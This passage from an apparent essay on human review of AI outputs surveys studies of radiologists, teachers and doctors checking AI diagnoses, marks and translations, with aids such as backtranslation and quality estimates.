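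Experience may have helped so much here because of the kinds of error involved. When an AI falsely marks an aneurysm, a specialist can recognise the marked structure as a normal vessel. The written cases described everything relevant in the image, so nobody had to search for what the AI had missed. The experienced readers in the study by Taib and colleagues did have to search, and they overlooked most of the cancers the AI had missed. Experience probably protects better against false findings than against omissions, but the groups were too small, and the tasks too different, to settle this.

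In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who have less expertise in reading them. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it had the AI label, but the other doctors did not. Wrong advice led to significantly worse diagnoses under either label. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to follow advice, which would also explain why second readers in English screening were more likely to agree with a recall decision when they could see it.

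### Too little weight on the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues give a very different account in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2026). They had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and compared the radiologists' judgements with those of an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence correctly. They concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own evidence. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of that evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

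Doctors ignore good advice in other settings too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Radiologists in the Dutch programme also discounted their colleagues' findings. They reviewed 713 mammograms that only the radiographers had flagged, this time knowing what the radiographers had seen. Their referrals led to 36 cancer diagnoses, but they did not refer another 28 women whose cancers were found later.

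People can give an AI too little weight overall and still accept many of its errors. Suppose a reader is right in 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, an AI is right in 95%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 230 cases, of which the AI is right in 190 and the reader in 40. Suppose also that the reader switches to the AI's answer in half of the disagreements, whether or not the AI is right.

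| Correct answers | Reader alone | Reader with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all 1,000 cases | 80% | 87.5% | 95% |
| In the 50 cases the AI gets wrong | 80% | 40% | 0% |

This reader would be more accurate over all cases if they deferred to the AI more often. An experiment limited to the AI's 50 errors would show that the reader's accuracy had halved, which might suggest that they trusted the AI too much. The drop from 71% to 39% that Taib and colleagues measured could therefore occur even if radiologists trust the AI too little on average. A reader who always deferred to the AI would be 95% accurate but would catch none of its errors. To be more accurate than the AI alone, a reader has to recognise which disagreements the AI is wrong about.

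A radiologist who treats the AI's agreement as independent evidence can become overconfident. Suppose disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, and the AI also gives odds of 4 to 1. If the AI relied on separate evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If it reacted to the same shadow, the odds would still be 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who assumes the evidence is separate will be too confident whenever the shadow has misled them both. Reading the X-ray independently does not solve the problem, because two readers can separately reach the same wrong answer.

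Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI alone than to a person assisted by AI. That advice is meant to produce the best diagnoses on average, but someone whose job is to catch the AI's errors may reasonably accept more false alarms in order to catch more of them.

### The Swedish screening trial

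AI support produced good results in a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk mammograms and one read the rest, and they could see the AI's assessment. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026.

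| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The trial showed that AI support was no worse for cancers diagnosed between screenings, though the difference there was not significant. According to Sánchez, the AI group also needed 44% fewer readings.

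Radiologists working with AI can find more cancers than they would without it even if they rarely catch the ones it misses, so better results for the team do not show that the radiologists caught the AI's errors. As an invented example, suppose 100 women have cancer and two radiologists working without AI would find 74 of the cancers. An AI system flags 78, and the radiologists agree with it on 77. They also find 4 of the 22 cancers it missed, or 18%. The team has then found 81 cancers, 7 more than the two radiologists would have found without AI.

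To measure how well the radiologists reviewed the AI, researchers would have to take the cancers that it scored as low risk and compare how many the radiologists flagged with how many they would have found without seeing the score. Taib and colleagues made that comparison, but with only 14 missed cancers and in a test where two-thirds of the women had cancer. In the Swedish trial, fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, so radiologists there would very rarely have seen a cancer that the AI had missed.

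## Correcting marks proposed by AI

Some schools and universities let an AI system propose a mark for a student's work, and a teacher then accepts or changes the mark. Unlike the radiologists, the teacher has a marking scheme that sets out what earns each mark. To check a proposed mark, she needs the student's answer, the scheme, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a valid answer that the scheme's author did not foresee.

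### What a marking scheme makes checkable

Suppose a student has to find the limit of (x² − 9)/(x − 3) as x approaches 3, which is the value the expression gets close to when x gets close to 3. Setting x to 3 gives 0/0, which has no value, so the student has to simplify first. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, give an early version of a scheme that fits this kind of question:

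- 2 points for noticing that the top and bottom are both zero
- 4 points for factorising, here into (x − 3)(x + 3)
- 2 points for cancelling the common part, x − 3
- 2 points for the answer, here 6

A school secretary who never learned about limits could mark many answers with this list. She would look for each line in turn and take off two points if a student had written 9 at the end instead of 6.

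Suppose a student replaces x with 3 + h. The expression becomes (6h + h²)/h, which simplifies to 6 + h and approaches 6 as h shrinks. This solution is correct, but it doesn't contain the factorisation worth four points. Another student divides x² by x and 9 by 3, gets x + 3, and also arrives at 6. That method is invalid (it would make (10 − 4)/(5 − 2) equal to 4 instead of 2), but the secretary expects to see both x + 3 and 6. With only the scheme to guide her, she could easily give the second student more points than the first.

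AI graders can give undeserved marks by matching surface features of an answer, and a reviewer who also works by matching is poorly placed to catch such errors. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that their model gave credit for "factorising" whenever any factorisation appeared, even one unrelated to the limit. It also sometimes gave full marks when an intermediate result resembled the final answer. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that a review of disputed marks on handwritten university exams lowered five AI marks because the AI had matched keywords in written answers.

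A marking scheme can also contain rules that a reviewer could not work out from mathematics alone. *Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) describes an AI grader for primary school mathematics in Singapore. One pupil named the correct angle but wrote its letters in lower case, and the AI gave 0 out of 1 because the marking guidelines require capitals. A mathematician without the guidelines would probably have wrongly overturned that mark.

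The grader in that study wrote its own marking scheme for each question from the guidelines and a model solution. The researchers attributed 37% of its errors to a mismatch between the scheme and how the question awarded partial credit. A teacher who only checks that the mark follows from the scheme will approve these errors, so she has to check the scheme against the question too.

Long essays are harder because nobody can list the steps of a good one. ai@cam's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI marks for long-form university work fell in the same degree band as the human marks only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university.

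### Greek teachers and a mark of 5 out of 10

Teachers can leave a wrong mark in place even when working out the right one takes only simple arithmetic. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers to an exercise, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The others saw one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what mark the exercise deserved.

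The table gives the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark. A teacher who accepted the 5 would be three points away.

| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Gap with a colleague's label | Gap with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

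The size of the gaps matters more than the label. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had given the harsh mark, they ended up 1.4 points from a mark they could have worked out by multiplying four by two. They had the ability to avoid these errors, just as experienced radiologists had the ability to detect many of the cancers they missed after seeing an AI's reading. Some teachers may have had other reasons for their marks, since several commented that grading should take account of illness or family circumstances. No group marked the same exercise without a proposed mark, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap the proposal caused.

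The teachers who deferred most to the harsh AI mark were not obviously the least able. The effect of the AI label was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these group differences are uncertain. They also suggest that teachers saw a harsh AI as more competent, but the evidence is weak because teachers rated the AI's ability only after marking and, on average, rated it below a colleague's in both scenarios.

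AI sometimes marks harshly in practice. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares AI marks with those of teaching assistants on 56 student projects. On a 100-point scale, GPT-6 Sol's marks averaged 48 points below the assistants', and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 41 below. The models used a slightly different marking scheme and had no report on whether the students' code ran. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), by contrast, the AI generally gave more points than the human examiners. A head of department who could not judge any of the projects herself could still notice a 40-point shift by comparing averages with an earlier year, but she could not tell from the averages which individual marks were wrong.

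### Tutors compared with lay participants

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise is specific and credits effort, so "good job" would not qualify. Everyone first went through the guidelines and examples, which gave the lay participants something like a marking scheme.

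Each participant judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. In four of the conditions, they saw a verdict from GPT-4, which was wrong on 4 of the 20 responses. Some of these conditions also highlighted parts of the praise, explained the verdict in writing, or did both. The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer.

| What participants saw | AI wrong: tutors | AI wrong: lay | AI right: tutors | AI right: lay |
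|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Verdict and both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Chen and colleagues call a wrong answer that matches a wrong AI verdict over-reliance. When participants saw only the verdict, over-reliance was 66.0% among tutors and 75.5% among lay participants, a significant difference. But both groups got more than half of the same items wrong without seeing any verdict, so many of the answers counted as over-reliance would have been wrong anyway. Seeing the verdict raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay participants. The groups did not differ significantly when they saw no verdict, or when the verdict came with written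 reasoning alone.

The tutors over-relied on the AI less than the lay participants did, but they were no better at telling its wrong verdicts from its correct ones. They rejected more of both. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, the tutors rejected 34.0% of the wrong verdicts and 20.6% of the correct ones, while the lay participants rejected 24.5% and 13.4%. Both pairs of rates give a d′, a measure of how well each group distinguished wrong verdicts from correct ones, of about 0.4. In the other three conditions with AI, d′ was also between 0.3 and 0.5 for both groups.

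This is weak evidence against expertise in general. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they judged praise no better than the lay participants did, so the study hardly compares people who can do the task with people who cannot. Some items were also debatable, because the two senior tutors who first labelled the responses did not always agree. As with the radiologists, catching more errors did not mean being more accurate overall. Participants would have been right 80% of the time if they had accepted every verdict, but when shown only the verdict, tutors were right 70% of the time and lay participants 74%.

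### Doubting a score without changing one's own

The experts who reviewed teaching videos for Dong and colleagues were much better at telling wrong AI scores from correct ones, with a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the planted scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. This difference is in the same direction as in the Greek experiment, but it could be due to chance because there were only 9 errors of one kind and 17 of the other.

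Those experts often doubted an AI score without changing their own rating. They revised 17% of their ratings after seeing a correct score, almost as many as after a planted error, so their revisions are very weak evidence of which scores they distrusted. Because they had already given their own ratings, leaving them unchanged kept the AI's error out. Only 17% of their revisions after a planted error moved towards the wrong score, so this happened in about 11 of 312 ratings.

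In most AI-assisted marking, the AI's mark is already entered, so a teacher who has doubts but moves on has approved it. A teacher who cannot work out the right mark is especially likely to do this. If the software has a separate way to record doubt, such as the five-point agreement scale that Dong and colleagues provided, she can pass the answer to a colleague without proposing a mark of her own.

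After the experts saw the AI's unaltered output, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. But the person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. When the researchers used only human ratings as the reference, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Nobody rated the videos a second time without AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

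### Marking mathematics tests in Brussels

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues used AI marking in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Students took six ten-minute tests on paper, which together could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20. GPT-5.1 marked each answer five times, and the software proposed the highest of the five marks. A human grader then saw the answer, all five marks and the model's reasoning, and accepted or changed the proposed mark.

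Choosing the highest of the five marks protects students when the AI marks too harshly by mistake, an error the Greek teachers were slower to correct when the mark was labelled as the AI's. But a single mark that is too generous can make the proposed mark wrong. If the five marks are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, the software proposes 9. The researchers tried to flag such cases automatically by measuring how much the five marks varied, but found no threshold that reliably separated real errors from harmless variation.

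Six experienced graders marked sets of 30 answers with and without AI. They took 23% less time with AI (95% confidence interval 1% to 41%), so the true saving could be anything from trivial to large. The paper's introduction instead gives a saving of 16%. Two graders were slower with AI when they used it first.

The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For two people marking without AI, kappa ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the question. For graders who saw the AI's proposal, agreement with the AI's median mark was between 0.87 and 0.91 on five of the six questions. On the remaining question, it was 0.79 for one grader and 0.50 for the other, because both required a step that the marking scheme did not mention.

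Close agreement between a grader and an AI is hard to interpret when the grader has already seen the AI's mark. If the AI gives 8 to an answer worth 5 and the grader lets it stand, kappa, the measure of agreement, goes up. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge signs in their results that graders anchored on the AI's marks. The graders who worked without AI provide a fairer comparison. Their marks typically differed from the AI's by one point out of ten, about as much as they differed from one another's.

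In about 3% of comparisons, the AI's mark was further from a grader's than any two graders' marks were from each other. The paper concludes that human checking effectively contained the AI's errors. These large disagreements show that graders were willing to reject some marks that were far from their own. But the researchers planted no errors and did not report how many wrong marks the graders accepted, so the study does not establish what share of the wrong marks graders caught or what share of the final marks were still wrong.

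British universities have struggled with the same trade-off between speed and scrutiny. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* describes a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback tools involving 38 colleges and universities. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports a concern from the pilot that oversight could be reduced to glancing at the work and the AI's feedback before clicking "next". Jisc's *The practicalities of keeping the human in the loop* (2026) points out that this is predictable when AI is used to reduce workload, since a full review would remove much of the benefit. It recommends that teachers make notes on the student's work before seeing the AI's feedback. This resembles an independent second read, but it helps only teachers who can judge the work without the AI, and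 it uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Staged explanations and confidence tags

Uma and colleagues tested whether a better explanation helps teachers decide which AI marks to accept. The 14 participants were primary school mathematics teachers with an average of 12 years' experience. For each of 32 answers, they could do the marking themselves or look at the AI's mark, which was tagged as high or low confidence. Half of the AI's marks had a staged explanation showing the relevant guideline, the marking scheme and the reason for each point, and the other half had a short summary of the AI's reasoning.

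Teachers accepted the AI's mark more often with staged explanations than with summaries, both when confidence was high (84% of answers versus 73%) and when it was low (48% versus 38%). The next table covers only the answers where teachers chose to see the AI's mark, and counts a changed mark as a flag.

| Explanation and confidence tag | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, high | 57% | 5% | 1.8 |
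| Staged, low | 62% | 14% | 1.4 |
| Summary, high | 64% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Summary, low | 69% | 36% | 0.9 |

Staged explanations made teachers less likely to change a correct mark to a wrong one. They did not help teachers catch more wrong marks, and teachers caught a slightly smaller share of them than with summaries. One teacher reasoned that the AI had used the correct scheme and guideline, "so it seems like its mark should be correct". With so few teachers, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

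Written reasoning led the tutors and lay participants who judged praise to accept more of the AI's verdicts, right or wrong, but did not help them tell which were right. The staged explanations may have worked better because teachers could compare each point with the pupil's answer, whereas the reasoning about praise was one more opinion to agree or disagree with. The tasks and participants differed too much to be sure. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a more direct test, in which a planned 1,500 teachers would see no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with its context and a one-sentence reason.

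The confidence tag mostly changed how much teachers trusted the AI overall. A low tag led them to change more wrong marks but also many more right ones, especially when they had only a summary. Some teachers distrusted the tag itself, and one asked how the AI's confidence could be accurate if its marks were not. When a pupil's working departed from the model solution, some teachers preferred to mark it themselves because they expected the AI to handle it badly. This is sensible for reviewers who can follow unusual working, and those who can't may still notice that it is unusual and pass it on.

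### When the teacher's mark is wrong

When a teacher and an AI disagree in ordinary marking, the teacher may be wrong. Uma and colleagues compared marks from human markers and an AI with marks that teachers had agreed on after review. On one-mark questions, the human markers were right 97% of the time and the AI 98%. On four-mark questions, which involve more partial credit, the human markers were right 72% of the time and the AI 84%.

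Two teachers may give an answer the same mark for different reasons, and a reviewer who compares only the marks will not see the difference. In a workshop that Uma and colleagues held before building their system, one teacher took off a mark for missing units, and another also took off one mark, but for both missing units and poor presentation. The first teacher then gave full marks to an answer with the right units but the same poor presentation, and a senior teacher ruled that this was wrong.

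*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* reviewed 19 disagreements between a human marker and the AI on a sample of 20 university exam papers. The review changed the AI's mark in 7 cases and the human's in 11, and confirmed the human's mark in the remaining case. The total went up on each of the four papers where human marks changed, often because the AI had been right to give partial credit. If the human marker had automatically overruled the AI, those students would have lost marks they had earned. A reviewer who cannot tell which of two marks is right can still send the answer to someone who can, which in this sample would have meant referring about one answer per paper.

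## Aids that turn unfamiliar output into something a reviewer can judge

When nobody better qualified is available, a reviewer who cannot judge an output may still be able to judge something made from it. Suppose a doctor who reads no Chinese wants to give a patient written instructions in Chinese. She cannot tell whether a translation is right, but she can have software translate it back into English and check whether the result means the same as what she wrote, a method called *backtranslation*. TiCoder does much the same for code by asking programmers about sample inputs and outputs.

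Backtranslation can also introduce errors. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, give an example in which the patient "had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed". The backtranslation reads "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". The Chinese translation correctly puts the loss of consciousness in the past, so the error in tense came from the backtranslation. A doctor who blamed the Chinese translation would be raising a false alarm.

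Some aids evaluate the output. *Quality estimation* software scores a translation without comparing it to a human translation, *error highlights* mark the words that software flags as wrong, and AI-written explanations describe what is good or bad about the output. Other aids give reviewers material to compare so they can judge the output themselves, such as a backtranslation, a table of questions answered from both versions, or the passages of a document that an AI answer should be based on.

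### A missing "no" and a wrong "depressed"

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, planted errors in machine translations from English into Dutch and Italian. They deleted the "no" from the translation of a sentence that began "No significant differences were found". An English speaker who reads no Dutch would see something different with each aid. Apart from the Dutch words, the entries below are invented.

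| Aid | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Quality estimate | A label such as "retains most of the meaning" |
| Error highlights | The words *significante verschillen* in colour |
| AI explanation | A few sentences that either mention the missing "no" or call the translation accurate |
| Backtranslation | "Significant differences were found" |
| Question-and-answer table | Were significant differences found? Original: no. Translation: yes. |

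The last two make the error obvious to anyone who reads English. Highlights work poorly for this error because a deleted word is no longer in the text to be highlighted.

Backtranslation can also hide an error. In a questionnaire example from Behr and Hanke (2019), the German version of "I have felt downhearted and depressed" used *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more than a low mood. The backtranslation, "I've felt low and depressed", looks fine because English uses "depressed" for both. In another of their examples, backtranslation exposed the error. A question about campaigning for charities and social movements came back as "election campaigning" because the German word was too narrow.

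Errors can also disappear for other reasons when the text is translated back. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" can come back perfect, and the system that translates back can recover the original meaning from a wrong translation. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) describes translation software that sometimes copied sentences instead of translating them, mostly sentences made up of names or titles. A sentence left in English comes back unchanged, so it matches the original perfectly.

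A question-and-answer table can have these problems too. *ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) builds the tables by having an AI model list the facts in the original, write questions about them, and answer each question twice, once from the original and once from a backtranslation. If one question was how the person in the questionnaire had felt, both answers would include "depressed". The tables also miss whatever the questions leave out, and Ki and colleagues found them weak at detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". Quality estimates and highlights don't need a backtranslation because the software compares the original with the translation directly. But a reviewer who cannot read the translation cannot check the software's results.

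### Doctors with no Chinese

Mehandru and colleagues compared an aid that gives reviewers a verdict with one that gives them something to check the output against. They showed 65 doctors 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, each with a Chinese translation by Google Translate. The doctors, who knew no Chinese, decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese and rated their confidence, first without help and then with an aid. For 35 doctors, the aid was a backtranslation into English. For the other 30, it was one of three labels from a quality estimator, ranging from "consistent with the source" to a warning that the translation misses significant parts.

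Three bilingual doctors had judged 13 of the translations inadequate and 9 at least moderately harmful. The table shows how many doctors rejected some of the harmful ones.

| Instruction | Clinical risk | Rejected with backtranslation | Rejected with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
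| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of the fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller, with no drinking or driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The doctors with quality estimates seem to have followed the labels. The estimator gave the epilepsy translation its worst label, and most of the doctors rejected it. It gave both high-risk translations the middle label, "retains most of the meaning", and about half or more of the doctors accepted them. The estimator rated two of the nine harmful translations as fully consistent with the original.

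Doctors who followed the labels strictly would still have made errors. A doctor who rejected every translation not labeled "consistent" would have caught 7 of the 9 harmful ones but also rejected 7 of the other 19. A doctor who rejected only those with the worst label would have caught 2 of the 9.

Quality estimates did better, however, on Mehandru and colleagues' measure of overall performance. Each decision added the doctor's confidence to the score if it was right and subtracted it if it was wrong. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimates, which was significant, and from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation, which was not.

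The published results don't include overall hit and false alarm rates, so they don't show directly whether backtranslation helped doctors tell good translations from bad ones or just made them reject more of both. But the flat overall score is a strong hint of the latter, because if backtranslation improved doctors' scores on bad translations, it must have lowered their scores on good ones by about as much. Doctors with backtranslation also scored higher on bad translations than doctors with quality estimates, who scored higher on good ones. Much of the benefit of backtranslation may therefore have come from greater suspicion. Some of the loss on good translations may reflect lower confidence rather than more rejections, because the score combines confidence with the decision to accept or reject.

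Greater suspicion can be the right response when a missed error might kill someone. The doctors were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, so a needless rejection would deprive the patient only of the written copy. Needless rejections would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful translations are rarer. In a 2019 study that Mehandru and colleagues cite, 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese carried a risk of clinically significant harm. Here the figure was 9 of 28, but the researchers had chosen the sentences partly for their difficulty.

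### Four aids for the same translations

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) reports the hit and false alarm rates that the experiment with doctors lacks. The study recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Participants saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, ten of which were safe to share. They decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual's review first. Each participant judged every translation without help, then again with one of four aids.

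| Aid | Correct decisions: before, then with aid | Hit rate with aid | False alarm rate with aid | d′ with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% → 64.7% | 55% | 25% | 0.8 |
| AI explanation | 63.4% → 69.3% | 68% | 29% | 1.0 |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% → 71.6% | 62% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% → 76.5% | 69% | 15% | 1.5 |

Without an aid, participants overall had a hit rate of 51% and a false alarm rate of 27%, for a d′ of about 0.6. All the aids except highlights significantly increased the share of correct decisions. Ki and colleagues report gains of 9.3% for explanations, 18.7% for backtranslation and 16.1% for question tables, relative to each group's starting score. In percentage points, the gains are 5.9, 11.3 and 10.6.

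The group given question tables had the best final results, but it also had the best results before seeing any aid. Backtranslation improved decisions by about as much from a lower starting point, and the final difference between the two groups was not significant. The evidence that either aid beats highlights is much stronger than the evidence that one of them beats the other.

With both aids, participants rejected more bad translations and fewer good ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. The doctors' results show no such improvement. One likely reason is that Ki and colleagues started from human translations and had an AI model plant the errors. A good human translation into Spanish should closely match the original when translated back, so any large difference points to a planted error. The doctors saw Google's Chinese translations, which Google had also translated back,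 and even acceptable sentences could come back in odd English.

Explanations raised the hit rate almost as much as question tables did, but did not reduce false alarms. They also led participants to change a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7 to 8% for backtranslation and question tables. Yet participants rated all three aids equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5.

Highlights failed because they marked words in Spanish. One participant saw no use in them for "anyone except people who already know Spanish".

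Noticing a problem is also easier than fixing one. *INVAR-Agri* cites an experiment in which 52 people used backtranslation while writing in a language they did not know. Backtranslation made them more confident in their translations but did not make the translations better.

### Highlights for people who know both languages

Sarti and colleagues tested whether highlighting words in machine translations helps professional translators correct them. Twenty-four translators edited translations of medical abstracts and social media posts containing 13 planted critical errors. Some saw no highlights, and others saw highlights based on what earlier editors had changed, on a trained quality estimator, or on how uncertain the translation system had been about each word.

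| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| From earlier editors | 65% | 63% |
| From the quality estimator | 62% | 60% |
| From the system's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

The paper reports an improvement of 16 to 20%, but these are percentage points, and the figures in the table give 16 to 19. In relative terms, editors with highlights dealt with 36% to 43% more of the planted errors. Only six editors worked with each type of highlight, so each percentage is based on 78 chances to fix an error, and a few careful or careless editors could change it considerably.

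The highlights based on uncertainty marked every planted error, but editors left 40% of them unchanged. They did no better than editors whose highlights marked fewer than two-thirds of the errors. One planted error deleted the "no" from "no significant differences were found". Half of the editors without highlights changed that passage, as did half of those with the quality estimator's highlights and a third of those with the other two kinds. A highlight shows editors where to look, but they still have to compare the passage with the original, because "significant differences were found" reads well without the "no".

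Most of the editors did not find the highlights useful, and some called them distracting. Most also said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the figures for planted errors seem to contradict this. They may have based their view on all the highlights, many of which marked correct text.

A better design may be to highlight the corresponding phrases in both languages. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat tested this in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) with people who knew both Portuguese and English. The highlights helped them find significantly more errors that reversed a sentence's meaning, such as "harms" in place of "benefits". Paired highlights show reviewers which phrases to compare instead of just giving them a verdict, but this only helps people who can read both languages. Some participants worried that relying on the highlights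 would make people overlook errors elsewhere in the text.

### Source passages and AI explanations

Reviewers of AI answers about a document can likewise choose between reading the evidence and reading an opinion about it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check 15 AI answers about three news articles on conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one placed a study in Alberta, Canada, when it was actually in Scotland.

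A third of the participants had the full article. Another third saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The rest saw an AI-written explanation, without the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
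| Hit rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 11% | 9% | 21% |

The last four rows are estimates from the two rows above them. Correct answers that people accept count towards both the share of right judgements and the share of accepted answers, so they cancel out when the second share is subtracted from the first. With 30% of answers wrong, the difference is 0.3 × (2H − 1), where H is the hit rate, the share of wrong answers that people reject. For the explanations, 0.808 − 0.865 = 0.3 × (2H − 1), so H is about 0.40.

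Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read the explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers, and about a fifth of the answers they accepted were wrong. Their d′ was close to that of the other groups, so the explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, rather than worse at telling the two apart. People who saw passages rejected more correct answers than those with the full article, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer.

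In the translation experiment, explanations helped people catch a larger share of the errors, the opposite of their effect in Irons and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because the AIs were given different instructions. Ki and colleagues asked a model to evaluate the translation, while Irons and colleagues asked theirs to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. Irons and colleagues also told participants that a different AI would explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In both experiments people moved towards the verdict they read, so the benefit depended on how often that verdict was right.

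For lists and summaries, which draw on more of the article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. People with the full text also scored somewhat higher than those with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reviewers can therefore reasonably save time by checking simple facts against passages, but they may need the whole document to check a summary.

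### Different errors, readable evidence

An aid can expose an error in the output only if it does not make the same error. Translating back with the system that produced the translation is therefore risky, because a system that wrongly pairs two words may do so in both directions.

Combining two aids adds little when they catch mostly the same errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested automatic checks on 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Each check selected the riskiest 20% for review. Backtranslation caught 139 of about 207 major errors. A simpler score, based partly on how novel the source text was, caught 147, including 128 of the same errors. Both checks missed 49 errors, compared with about 20 if their misses had been independent. Adding backtranslation to the simpler score, with the same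 amount of review, raised the share of major errors caught from about 71% to 72.5%.

The reviewer also has to understand what the aid shows. Backtranslation suits doctors because they know which differences from the original English matter. "Vein injection" is an odd way to describe placing an IV, but a doctor can judge whether it would mislead a patient. Someone without medical training could compare the same two English sentences but would be less able to tell which differences matter.

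The housing manager can check parts of her report against source passages. If the AI system cites the department's definition of an eviction, she can ask for the paragraph and read it. She could also ask for the statistical model's predictions for ten neighbourhoods she knows well, and she would notice if they were absurd. But a model can predict evictions accurately and still misestimate the subsidy's effect, for example if families already less likely to be evicted were more likely to apply for it. Her comparison would then look fine, just as the German questionnaire did when "depressed" was translated back as "depressed".

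## What happens to errors when AI is trained on reviewers' approval

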